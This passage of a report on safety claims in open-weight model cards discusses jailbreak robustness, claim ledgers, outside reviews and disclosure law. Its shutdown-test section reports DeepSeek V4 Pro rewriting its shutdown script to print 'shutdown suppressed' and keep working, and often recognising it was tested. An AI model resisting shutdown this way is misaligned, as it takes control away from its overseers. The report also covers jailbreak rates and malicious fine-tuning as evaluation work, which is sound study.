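
Thinking Machines seems to have recognised part of this problem. It wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability was "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, made harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that neither model meaningfully broadened access to them because equally strong models were already available. But that doesn't by itself show whether handling images and sound makes those abilities easier to use.

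OpenAI stated the same conclusion with two levels of confidence in one model card. In the introduction, it wrote that it had found that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Eight pages later, it wrote only that it believed such an advance was "unlikely". Both statements relied on the same evidence, that at least one existing open-weight model came close on most of the tests. This evidence better supports "unlikely", and a claims reviewer should require the more cautious wording in the introduction, since many people will read nothing else.

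The tests behind the comparison weren't quite equal either. On long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss could browse the web, but the three rival open-weight models couldn't. OpenAI disclosed this next to the results, which is the right way to handle unequal settings that a developer can't avoid.

Comparing models across different companies' cards is harder. Concordia AI argues in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models are neither standardised nor independently verified. If one developer reports a refusal rate of 98 percent and another reports 91 percent, the second may simply have written harder prompts.

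A model card also can't claim that a model is safe just because it ranks below others in capability. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, put the model's general capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Concordia AI tested the later 0813 version in five areas of danger and found it behind the best open and closed models in all of them, but warned that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use. A weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one if it helps anyone who asks and strangers can't misuse the stronger one.

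### Robustness, with and without guardrails

A robustness claim should name the attacks. OpenAI described both gpt-oss models as "relatively robust to known jailbreaks" after testing them on harmful requests with known jailbreaks inserted. Depending on the topic, 97.9 to 99.3 percent of the larger model's answers were acceptable. The word "known" matters because attackers can also adapt jailbreaks to a model's responses. When Concordia AI did this to V4 Pro, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

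The tested set-up also has to match the product. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's guardrails improved resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, the model performed at least as well on safety as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek could make that claim about its hosted service, but not in the model card for the downloadable weights, which don't include the guardrails.

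DeepSeek-R1, an earlier open-weight model, had a similar gap. According to the news site Parameter, DeepSeek's own evaluation gave R1 and another DeepSeek model slightly above-average safety scores in a comparison that included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek also judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. Parameter gives no rates for either set-up and doesn't say whether the controls were on when R1 earned the above-average scores, which is what someone planning to run the bare weights most needs to know.

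CAISI later got a much worse result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an updated version, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's hosted service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Bias in the choice of tests is unlikely to account for a gap that large, although the US government wanted to promote American AI and its press release was openly triumphant.

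"Slightly above average" and "94 percent" could both be accurate, since they come from different tests and perhaps different versions of R1. A card that reported only "slightly above average" would badly mislead someone building a public chatbot on the weights.

### The shutdown test

The most widely reported number in Concordia AI's assessment comes from a test of whether the model would let itself be switched off. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model was given a job in a work environment containing a script to shut it down once the job was finished. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

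Concordia AI reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of "relevant cases" without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure, 39 percent, in a different test of a different DeepSeek model, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The table lists the four results.

| Tester | Checkpoint | Condition | How often the model disabled the shutdown |
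|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Without guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told explicitly to allow shutdown | 2% |

None of these results supports the general claim that "Tests show that DeepSeek models resist shutdown 40 percent of the time." In Fangcun AI's test, an explicit instruction cut the rate from 39 percent to 2 percent, so a claim that doesn't mention the instructions could be wrong by a factor of almost 20.

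Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release V4.1 Flash-1017 until 17 October. The group may have spent the first two weeks testing the older models it compared with the new one. Anyone citing the work in a model card would have to establish which checkpoint produced each number.

Faisal notes that Concordia AI's public summary gives percentages but not the number of cases, the prompts or the model's permissions. With 25 cases in each condition, the model would have rewritten the script in ten cases without guardrails and three with guardrails, and the 95 percent interval around the 40 percent figure would run from about 21 to 61 percent. With 250 cases in each condition, the interval would run from about 34 to 46 percent.

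Concordia AI adds that the model often appeared to recognise the shutdown benchmark as a test. Faisal reports that it appeared to do so in 80 percent of the runs without guardrails, so the 40 percent figure isn't a forecast for ordinary use.

DeepSeek could still write a sound sentence for the card: "In Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases, and it often appeared to recognise the test." It could add the 12 percent figure for comparison, but if it printed only that figure, people who downloaded the weights would expect protection they don't have.

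### A claim ledger

A claim ledger is a table that lists every safety sentence in a model card with the evidence for it. The one below is a proposal, filled in for an invented company that ran its safety gate on the weights it saved on 3 March.

| Sentence in the card | Checkpoint | Settings | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model gave harmful answers to 4 of the 1,000 prompts in suite 2.1." | 3 March | No extra instructions, reasoning on, temperature 1.0 | 4 of 1,000 | Single requests in English |
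| "With a well-known jailbreak added, it gave 61 harmful answers." | 3 March | The same, plus one public jailbreak | 61 of 1,000 | Other jailbreaks may work better |
| "A version that we trained to comply completed none of our ten hacking tasks." | Altered copy of 3 March | Two engineers for two weeks, ten tries per task | 0 of 10 | It might still complete up to 26 percent of similar tasks |
| "An outside firm tested the model for help with weapons." | 20 February | Five days of hosted access | No serious concerns | The firm tested an earlier checkpoint |

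The reviewer checks whether the sentence in each row claims more than the result and the limit support. The last sentence does, because the outside firm did not test the weights that the company is publishing. The company can change it to "An outside firm tested an earlier version" or pay for another test. Any sentence that has no row is removed from the card.

A ledger is most useful when something changes, such as when the company publishes a compressed copy of the model. Nobody has tested that file, so all four sentences need new evidence or a note that they apply to the original. The same goes for a new checkpoint with a last-minute fix. The company should also check its launch post and press release against the ledger, because far more people will read those than the card.

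Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a model being advertised with another checkpoint's score. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, whose weights Meta didn't release. LMArena stated that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

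Meta's announcement called the high-scoring model an "experimental chat version", so its sentence was accurate, but many readers thought the score applied to the weights they were downloading. In a ledger, the checkpoint column would have listed a file that Meta wasn't publishing, and a reviewer could have insisted that Meta report a score for the released model or no score at all.

LMArena measures popularity, so the mistake put nobody in danger. A similar mistake with a safety score could do more damage. For example, a company might test the checkpoint behind its own chat service, which has had extra refusal training, and report the result in the model card for a version without that training.

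### Claims about outside experts

The ledger's last row is a process claim. Such claims are easy to overstate because a respected name impresses readers by itself. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and another outside expert, Daniel Kang, to review how it attacked gpt-oss. The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour session to question the researchers.

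The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on fixing laboratory protocols and wrote a new test on the same subject, with questions the model couldn't have seen. It also described the three highly urgent recommendations it hadn't adopted.

Based on these facts, OpenAI can claim that outside experts reviewed its method and that it adopted half of their recommendations. It can't claim that outside experts confirmed the model is safe, because reviewing a method is different from approving a result. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the counts, which are much more informative than a list of the reviewers' names would have been.

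A model card that calls Concordia AI's assessment "independent" should also state the terms of the arrangement, so that readers can judge whether it was independent enough. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI states that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings.

### Leaving out bad results

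A model card can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If the company in the ledger deleted the row about the jailbreak, the remaining sentences would still be accurate, but a reader would see four harmful answers in 1,000 and would not know that a widely known jailbreak raises the number to 61.

The gpt-oss card shows how much can depend on which results a developer includes. OpenAI tested the models on its standard set of forbidden requests and on a newer, harder set with long conversations that look more like real use. The table gives, for three categories, the share of answers that OpenAI's graders judged acceptable.

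| Category | gpt-oss-120b, standard set | gpt-oss-120b, harder set | gpt-oss-20b, standard set | gpt-oss-20b, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 100% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 65.6% |
| Violent crime | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 74.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 100% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 86.6% |

If OpenAI had reported only the standard set, the larger model would have looked perfect in all three categories. OpenAI published results from both sets and explained that its recent models do so well on the older, standard set that it is no longer very informative.

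Publishing the full table also lets readers correct the text around it. OpenAI writes that gpt-oss-20b did worse than its closed model o4-mini on violent crime in the harder set, but the table shows that gpt-oss-120b did too, scoring 81.7 percent against o4-mini's 84.5. That gap may be due to chance, and readers can't tell because the table doesn't give the number of prompts. Even so, a claims reviewer should have asked OpenAI to mention the larger model as well.

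OpenAI's website has a short version of the card that contains only the introduction. It repeats the claims that gpt-oss-120b stays below the High thresholds and doesn't significantly advance open models in biology, but omits the weaker results in the full card. In one test, a user tried to get the model to ignore its operator's instructions. The larger model resisted 78 percent of the time, the smaller one 64 percent and o4-mini 92 percent. On questions about real people, the two gpt-oss models gave false answers about half the time, compared with 36 percent for o4-mini. A business that wanted an assistant to deal with strangers would need these results more than the biology results.

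A summary that includes a developer's most favorable safety conclusions should also include the results most likely to change a reader's mind, or at least mention that the full card contains such results. For each result left out, the reviewer can ask whether a sensible person who saw it would choose a different model or add another guardrail.

DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks" by September 2025 without publishing the results, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025). The newspaper noted that American companies published such findings and Chinese ones didn't. Readers can't infer much from this silence, because a company might withhold good results as well as bad ones.

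### Reasons to withhold a result

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things out of a card. If a developer publishes a working jailbreak, people will use it. A full account of a biology test could include the questions, the model's best answers and the steps where it helped most, and a malicious reader could learn from all of these.

Developers and testers need to keep test questions out of later models' training data, so SecureBio keeps its 350 virology questions private. When OpenAI let its models browse the web while answering them, it blocked certain sites, ran a program to flag signs of cheating and had people check every flagged run.

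Neither reason justifies withholding the score. OpenAI published its models' results on the 350 questions and compared them with those of human experts, without publishing the questions. Nobody can learn how to complete the tasks by reading that "the model completed three of ten tasks". A developer can usually publish the score, the type of task and the number of items, show the sensitive details to a few vetted reviewers, and keep the answers private.

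Withholding even the score would mostly keep it from defenders, hosting companies and small businesses that can't afford to test the model themselves. Skilled attackers can run their own tests once they have the weights, and amateurs will hear the results from them. The best argument for withholding the score is that publishing it would save attackers some work in choosing a model, for example when five open-weight models look equally capable but one is far better at designing toxins. But if a score is so alarming that publishing it would be dangerous, the developer should probably withhold the weights.

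In rare cases, a rough result such as "above the median expert" may be a fair compromise, because it warns readers without ranking the model precisely. This works only if the developer uses the same categories for good and bad results. A company that prints exact figures when a model does well, but only "within acceptable limits" when it doesn't, is reporting selectively.

Companies also withhold results to protect themselves. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, report that official caution in Beijing drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. Press coverage can have a similar effect. DeepSeek paid for a broad assessment in which its model did better on safety than its predecessor, but the headlines were about the shutdown script, while a competitor that tested nothing got no headlines.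 Companies understandably fear bad publicity, but that fear is no reason for readers to accept a model card that leaves out the bad results.

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer left out a result because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. A developer can make its caution more believable by deciding what to withhold when it pins the tests, before it knows the scores. The card can then list every test the developer ran, including those with missing results, and explain each gap: "We tested the model on planning a biological attack. We are withholding the score under a rule that we adopted on 1 February." ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has promised to list the risks it has evaluated in its future cards, which would provide some of this information. A reader who learns that a score exists can at least ask for it, or treat the model with more caution until someone else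 has run the test.

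## Who reviews safety claims and what outsiders can check

A claim ledger does little good if only the people who wrote the model card check it. In a separate claims review, people who did not build the model and are not responsible for its launch compare the draft card with the company's full internal results. The company publishes the card only after these reviewers agree that the evidence supports each sentence.

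Developers have published more about who approves a release than about who checks the wording of the model card. Google keeps Gemma's testers separate from the team that builds the model, and DeepSeek's ethics committee approves the release of its stronger models' weights, but neither arrangement covers the card's wording.

### Two reviews of one model

The gate's signatory decides whether the company may upload the weights. That person should stick closely to the pinned tests and not use extra results to pass a model that fails them. A claims reviewer decides whether the model card would leave readers with a false belief. Any result that could change a reader's mind is relevant to that decision, including results from tests the gate didn't require.

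| | Gate's signatory | Claims reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish the weights | Whether the card would mislead its readers |
| Test results needed | The pinned tests on the final checkpoint | Every run, including pilots, abandoned tests and earlier checkpoints |
| Other documents needed | The threshold, the decision rule and the record of any changes to the suite | The draft card, launch post and press release, outside testers' full reports, and any waiver |
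| Power | To hold the weights | To cut, reword or add a sentence |
| Cost of a mistake | Nobody can recall the weights | The company can correct the card, but old copies stay in use |

Suppose a model gives four harmful answers to 1,000 English prompts and passes its gate. A month earlier, an engineer had tried 200 of the prompts in Spanish and counted 18 harmful answers, or 9 percent. The draft card gives only the English result and adds that the model works in 30 languages. Both statements are true, but a clinic in Madrid would expect the model to be far safer in Spanish than the engineer's test suggests. The claims reviewer should add the Spanish result, with a note that it comes from a small pilot on an earlier checkpoint.

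A reviewer who received only the gate's file would have approved the draft. Reviewers therefore need a numbered log of every safety test the company started, with the reason for each one it abandoned.

If a model fails a condition and the chief executive grants a waiver, the developer can still be honest in the model card by reporting the failed condition and the reason for publishing the model anyway.

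### Employers, lawyers and delay

The reviewers have an obvious conflict of interest because they work for the company whose launch they might spoil. Keeping them off the launch team removes the most direct pressure, but the same executives still decide their promotions, and the reviewers may own company shares. The company can't remove this conflict completely, but it can reduce it by having the reviewers report to a board committee and by recording every disagreement.

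Outside reviewers have a weaker conflict of interest than developers do, since they usually want the next contract. They can protect their independence through the terms of the work, as Concordia AI did with a fee that didn't depend on its findings about DeepSeek's model. In December 2025, Transformer reported that a new group of evaluators, including METR and RAND, was starting with a standard called AEF-1, which sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency.

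But outsiders see only what the company gives them, while an employee can search the test logs and ask the engineer who ran the Spanish pilot. The objection is a good reason to add an outside review but not to drop the internal one, whose reviewers have better access.

Company lawyers will often support the reviewer in objecting to an unsupported claim such as "safe to deploy", because it exposes the company to legal action. But it's usually easier to sue over a statement than over an omission, so lawyers would also prefer to publish a short model card. If no one else checks their edits, they may cut embarrassing jailbreak results along with the unsupported claims.

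A sensible rule would let lawyers change the wording of a result but require the reviewer's consent to remove it. If they remove it, the model card should include the reason, as it would for any other withheld result.

Delay is the weakest of these objections. At half an hour per sentence, one person could check a card with 40 safety sentences in 20 hours, and much of that work can start before the final results arrive. The company can draft "The model gave harmful answers to __ of the 1,000 prompts" weeks earlier and agree on the wording before anyone knows the number. If the reviewer and the launch team still disagree about a favourable sentence on launch day, the company can leave it out and publish the rest. It can't do the same with a disputed bad result, because the review is supposed to prevent such omissions.

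### An outside review of OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

METR reviewed the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out before releasing gpt-oss-120b, and published its account in October 2025. METR aimed to help establish whether an attacker could train the model past the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its research paper, details of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried the method. The reviewers were therefore commenting on a plan, and OpenAI took their recommendations into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

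OpenAI also set the limits of the review. A recommendation was in scope only if it would draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or add a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. Those limits suit a company about to launch a model, but they exclude slow work, such as a trial of how much the model helps novices in a laboratory.

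METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Highly urgent | Urgent and carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more capability | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

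In its model card, OpenAI credits itself with nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The counts of urgent recommendations also conflict. OpenAI reported 22 recommendations from all its reviewers, 12 of them highly urgent, but if six of METR's 17 were urgent, the other five could bring the total to 11 at most. These differences are small and probably come from how each side classified the items, but a claims reviewer with both lists would have found them in a few minutes.

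Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the three other biology tests then in use, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. METR asked for further checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training examples in which o3 had deliberately inserted errors into biology protocols.

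OpenAI acted on three more of the urgent items. It stated the computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have. It published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers could tell refusals from inability. It also showed how scores changed as the model used more computing to answer, though only for one test.

The reviewers got much less in response to the sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had used to register them.

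If those thresholds exist in the form OpenAI described, its decision was closer to a pinned gate than its public documents suggest. But registering a threshold privately does not reassure outsiders. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and share each version with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

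METR is explicit about most of what its review left out. It didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights. The review covered biology and hacking but not AI self-improvement. OpenAI asked METR to consider whether the justification for the thresholds was clear, not whether it was valid. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights for anyone to build on.

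The terms of the review also limited what its readers could learn. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft. This was the only material cut, and it came from the discussion of OpenAI's thresholds, where OpenAI's answer had satisfied the reviewers least. OpenAI's reason, that drafts are confidential, is a normal one in business, and METR did well to disclose the cut.

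### Later reviews of open-weight releases

Some later publishers gave outsiders the model itself. Thinking Machines had four organisations test Inkling before its release. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project gave release candidates of its open models to three outside bodies that year: Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for hacking, the defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus for overall risk, and Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory, for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats.

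Apertus's own testers tried each candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they chose because it has a different alphabet and fewer resources but many speakers in Switzerland. For misuse such as weapons and disinformation, they also tested copies with the refusals edited out. This is close to the proper test for a decision on open weights, though a stronger attack would also train the model to become better at biology or hacking. The head of safety and security then made a recommendation, which went to whoever decided on the release, along with the full test report. Two of the three outside bodies belong to the Swiss government, which also funds the universities behind Apertus, so they are independent of the developers but not of the project's main sponsor.

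Outside testers have little power even with good access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside tests achieve little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. The article is about a closed model, whose developer can still act on a warning after release, which a publisher of open weights can't do.

Tse and colleagues propose an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones, but this would apply to almost no current release. Auditing any model that sets a new record among open-weight models would be far more useful, because such a release gives attackers capabilities they couldn't already download.

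### What the law requires

*Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, complained that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. That is still true of many publishers of open weights, but it was already too broad a claim about the largest developers, because California's SB 53 had been in force since January.

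SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

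The law covers open weights, since letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The summary can go in the model card. The developer may redact details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule proposed above for lawyers' cuts is similar.

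The definitions exclude a great deal, however. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would usually fall outside it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is more than some important open-weight models have used. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so the total is no more than

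2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24,

or about a thirteenth of the threshold. If OpenAI released the same model today, California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover it. The rule on statements about the company's framework might, because it applies to the developer's compliance in general.

Low revenue exempts some other publishers from the duty to publish risk assessments and from the penalties. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the company would be too small for either to apply even if GLM-5.3 used enough computing to count as a frontier model.

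New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian law closely, including on misleading statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

General consumer-protection law reaches far more companies because it has no revenue or computing threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The Commission alleged that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general text in independent tests, and that the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing. A developer would make much the same mistake if it tested its model in English and advertised the result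 for 30 languages.

The Commission could probably treat a free download as commercial if a company uses it to attract customers. It has little authority over universities and most nonprofits. It can pursue foreign companies whose practices foreseeably harm Americans, but collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing would be difficult.

The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a model report before putting the model on the European market. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, its test results and any reports from outside evaluators. The company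 publishes at most a summary, so European officials may see evidence that readers of the model card can't.

The AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. It applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that refuse must still comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines on providers that give misleading information in response to its requests, among other violations.

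| Rule | What it covers | Open-weight publishers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework; published risk summaries | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Any deceptive claim in business | Companies of any size, but few universities or nonprofits |
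| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessments and reports to the AI Office | Providers of models with systemic risk that offer them in Europe |

The US government also has a voluntary process for testing advanced models, which resulted from a June 2026 executive order. The Next Web reported that the process covered certain closed models and apparently left out open ones. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public.

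### How much developers disclose

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), from RAND and elsewhere, proposed four kinds of evaluation (PE1 to PE4) suited to the particular risks of open weights. They systematically reviewed how publishers tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

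The researchers proposed the criteria themselves, so a low score is partly because the criteria didn't exist when developers ran their tests. Still, the result agrees with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites this study among several when it describes tests under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. The Consensus adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

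The most quoted figure on disclosure is SemiAnalysis's finding that Chinese AI developers published safety tests for 3.6 percent of their model releases, which reached most readers through a Reuters story. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main counts. The survey covered 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

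| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first and last rows leave 13 models, which presumably came with some safety information but no result that met the definition.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted figures and substantive findings on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe.

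They also didn't extend one model's result to its other sizes or versions. This is fair because a smaller or later version can behave differently, but it makes the percentage depend on how many versions a company publishes. A company that releases five sizes and tests only the largest scores 20 percent, while one that releases only the largest scores 100 percent for the same test. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against ranking companies by their percentages.

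The figure isn't specific to open weights, since the sample included models regardless of licence. It also doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. Many of the 857 were probably old or minor models that few people would expect to be dangerous.

In its survey, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 covered all three, but it came out two months after the survey ended.

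Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card for DeepSeek V3.2, which was released in December 2025, but allowed that DeepSeek might have run some without disclosing them. This is quite possible, because the South China Morning Post had reported three months earlier that the company was testing for frontier risks without publishing the results. V3.2 is often given as an example of a model that nobody tested, but the card shows only that DeepSeek reported no safety tests.

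A Future of Life Institute safety index published the same month found no public company-wide safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek has since published one.

Tests by other Chinese bodies fill only part of the gap. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and has found serious risks in some of its tests. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Outsiders can't check a model card against a result unless they know which model was tested.

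The safety claims in model cards are often too vague to check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that don't include the test method, the failures seen or the attacks that make the model less safe. The paper also found that the presence of safety terms depended more on which company wrote the card than on how popular the model was, so a widely used model may have a thinner safety section than an obscure one.

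Leading closed developers also leave gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a standard of 23 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. For eight of the criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully, and for 16, at least one met it fully or partly. But the reporting on individual tests was much worse than these combined results. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, some only partly, for ProtocolQA, a test that was later very important in the review of gpt-oss.

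### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework or any safeguard results of its own. Outsiders had no company safety numbers to verify, so they had to produce the first ones.

SaferAI's tasks covered offensive hacking and biology work that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, wrote that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. Government testers and the security firm Irregular also examined GLM-5.2. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved nothing in two sets of long, difficult tasks, although it often completed the early stages of an attack.

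| Tester | Capability | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology | Refused no tasks |
| CAISI | Hacking skill similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit tasks |
| AISI | Hacking skill similar to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier | No figure for GLM-5.2 |
| Irregular | Hacking skill similar to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable | No figure |

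The four groups used different tests and broadly agree on capability, so that finding is much stronger than it would be from any one group. They seem to disagree about refusals, but CAISI's own two results also differed depending on whether the request stated a malicious purpose. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but it would be false to say that it never refuses. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and less often than other Chinese models.

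Open weights made some of this work easier. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the tests or change the model partway through. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published science and mathematics tests to check its set-up, and got matching results. Anyone else can run the same file years from now. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed checkpoints, repeatable attacks and review by the wider community as advantages of evaluating open weights.

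Outsiders testing an open-weight model still need to know which settings its developer recommends or uses. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It also tested a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers.

Outside testers can do less through a hosted service than with a model's weights. Only Anthropic could have switched off the refusals that kept SaferAI from finishing its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7. A tester could remove GLM-5.2's refusals from a private copy, but CAISI chose not to, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. However, checking a claim about the guardrails on Z.ai's hosted service requires testing that service rather than the weights.

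All the results were published after GLM-5.2's release, too late to affect the upload. They could still help a hospital decide whether to use the model or how to defend itself against people who use it.

### What stays inside the company

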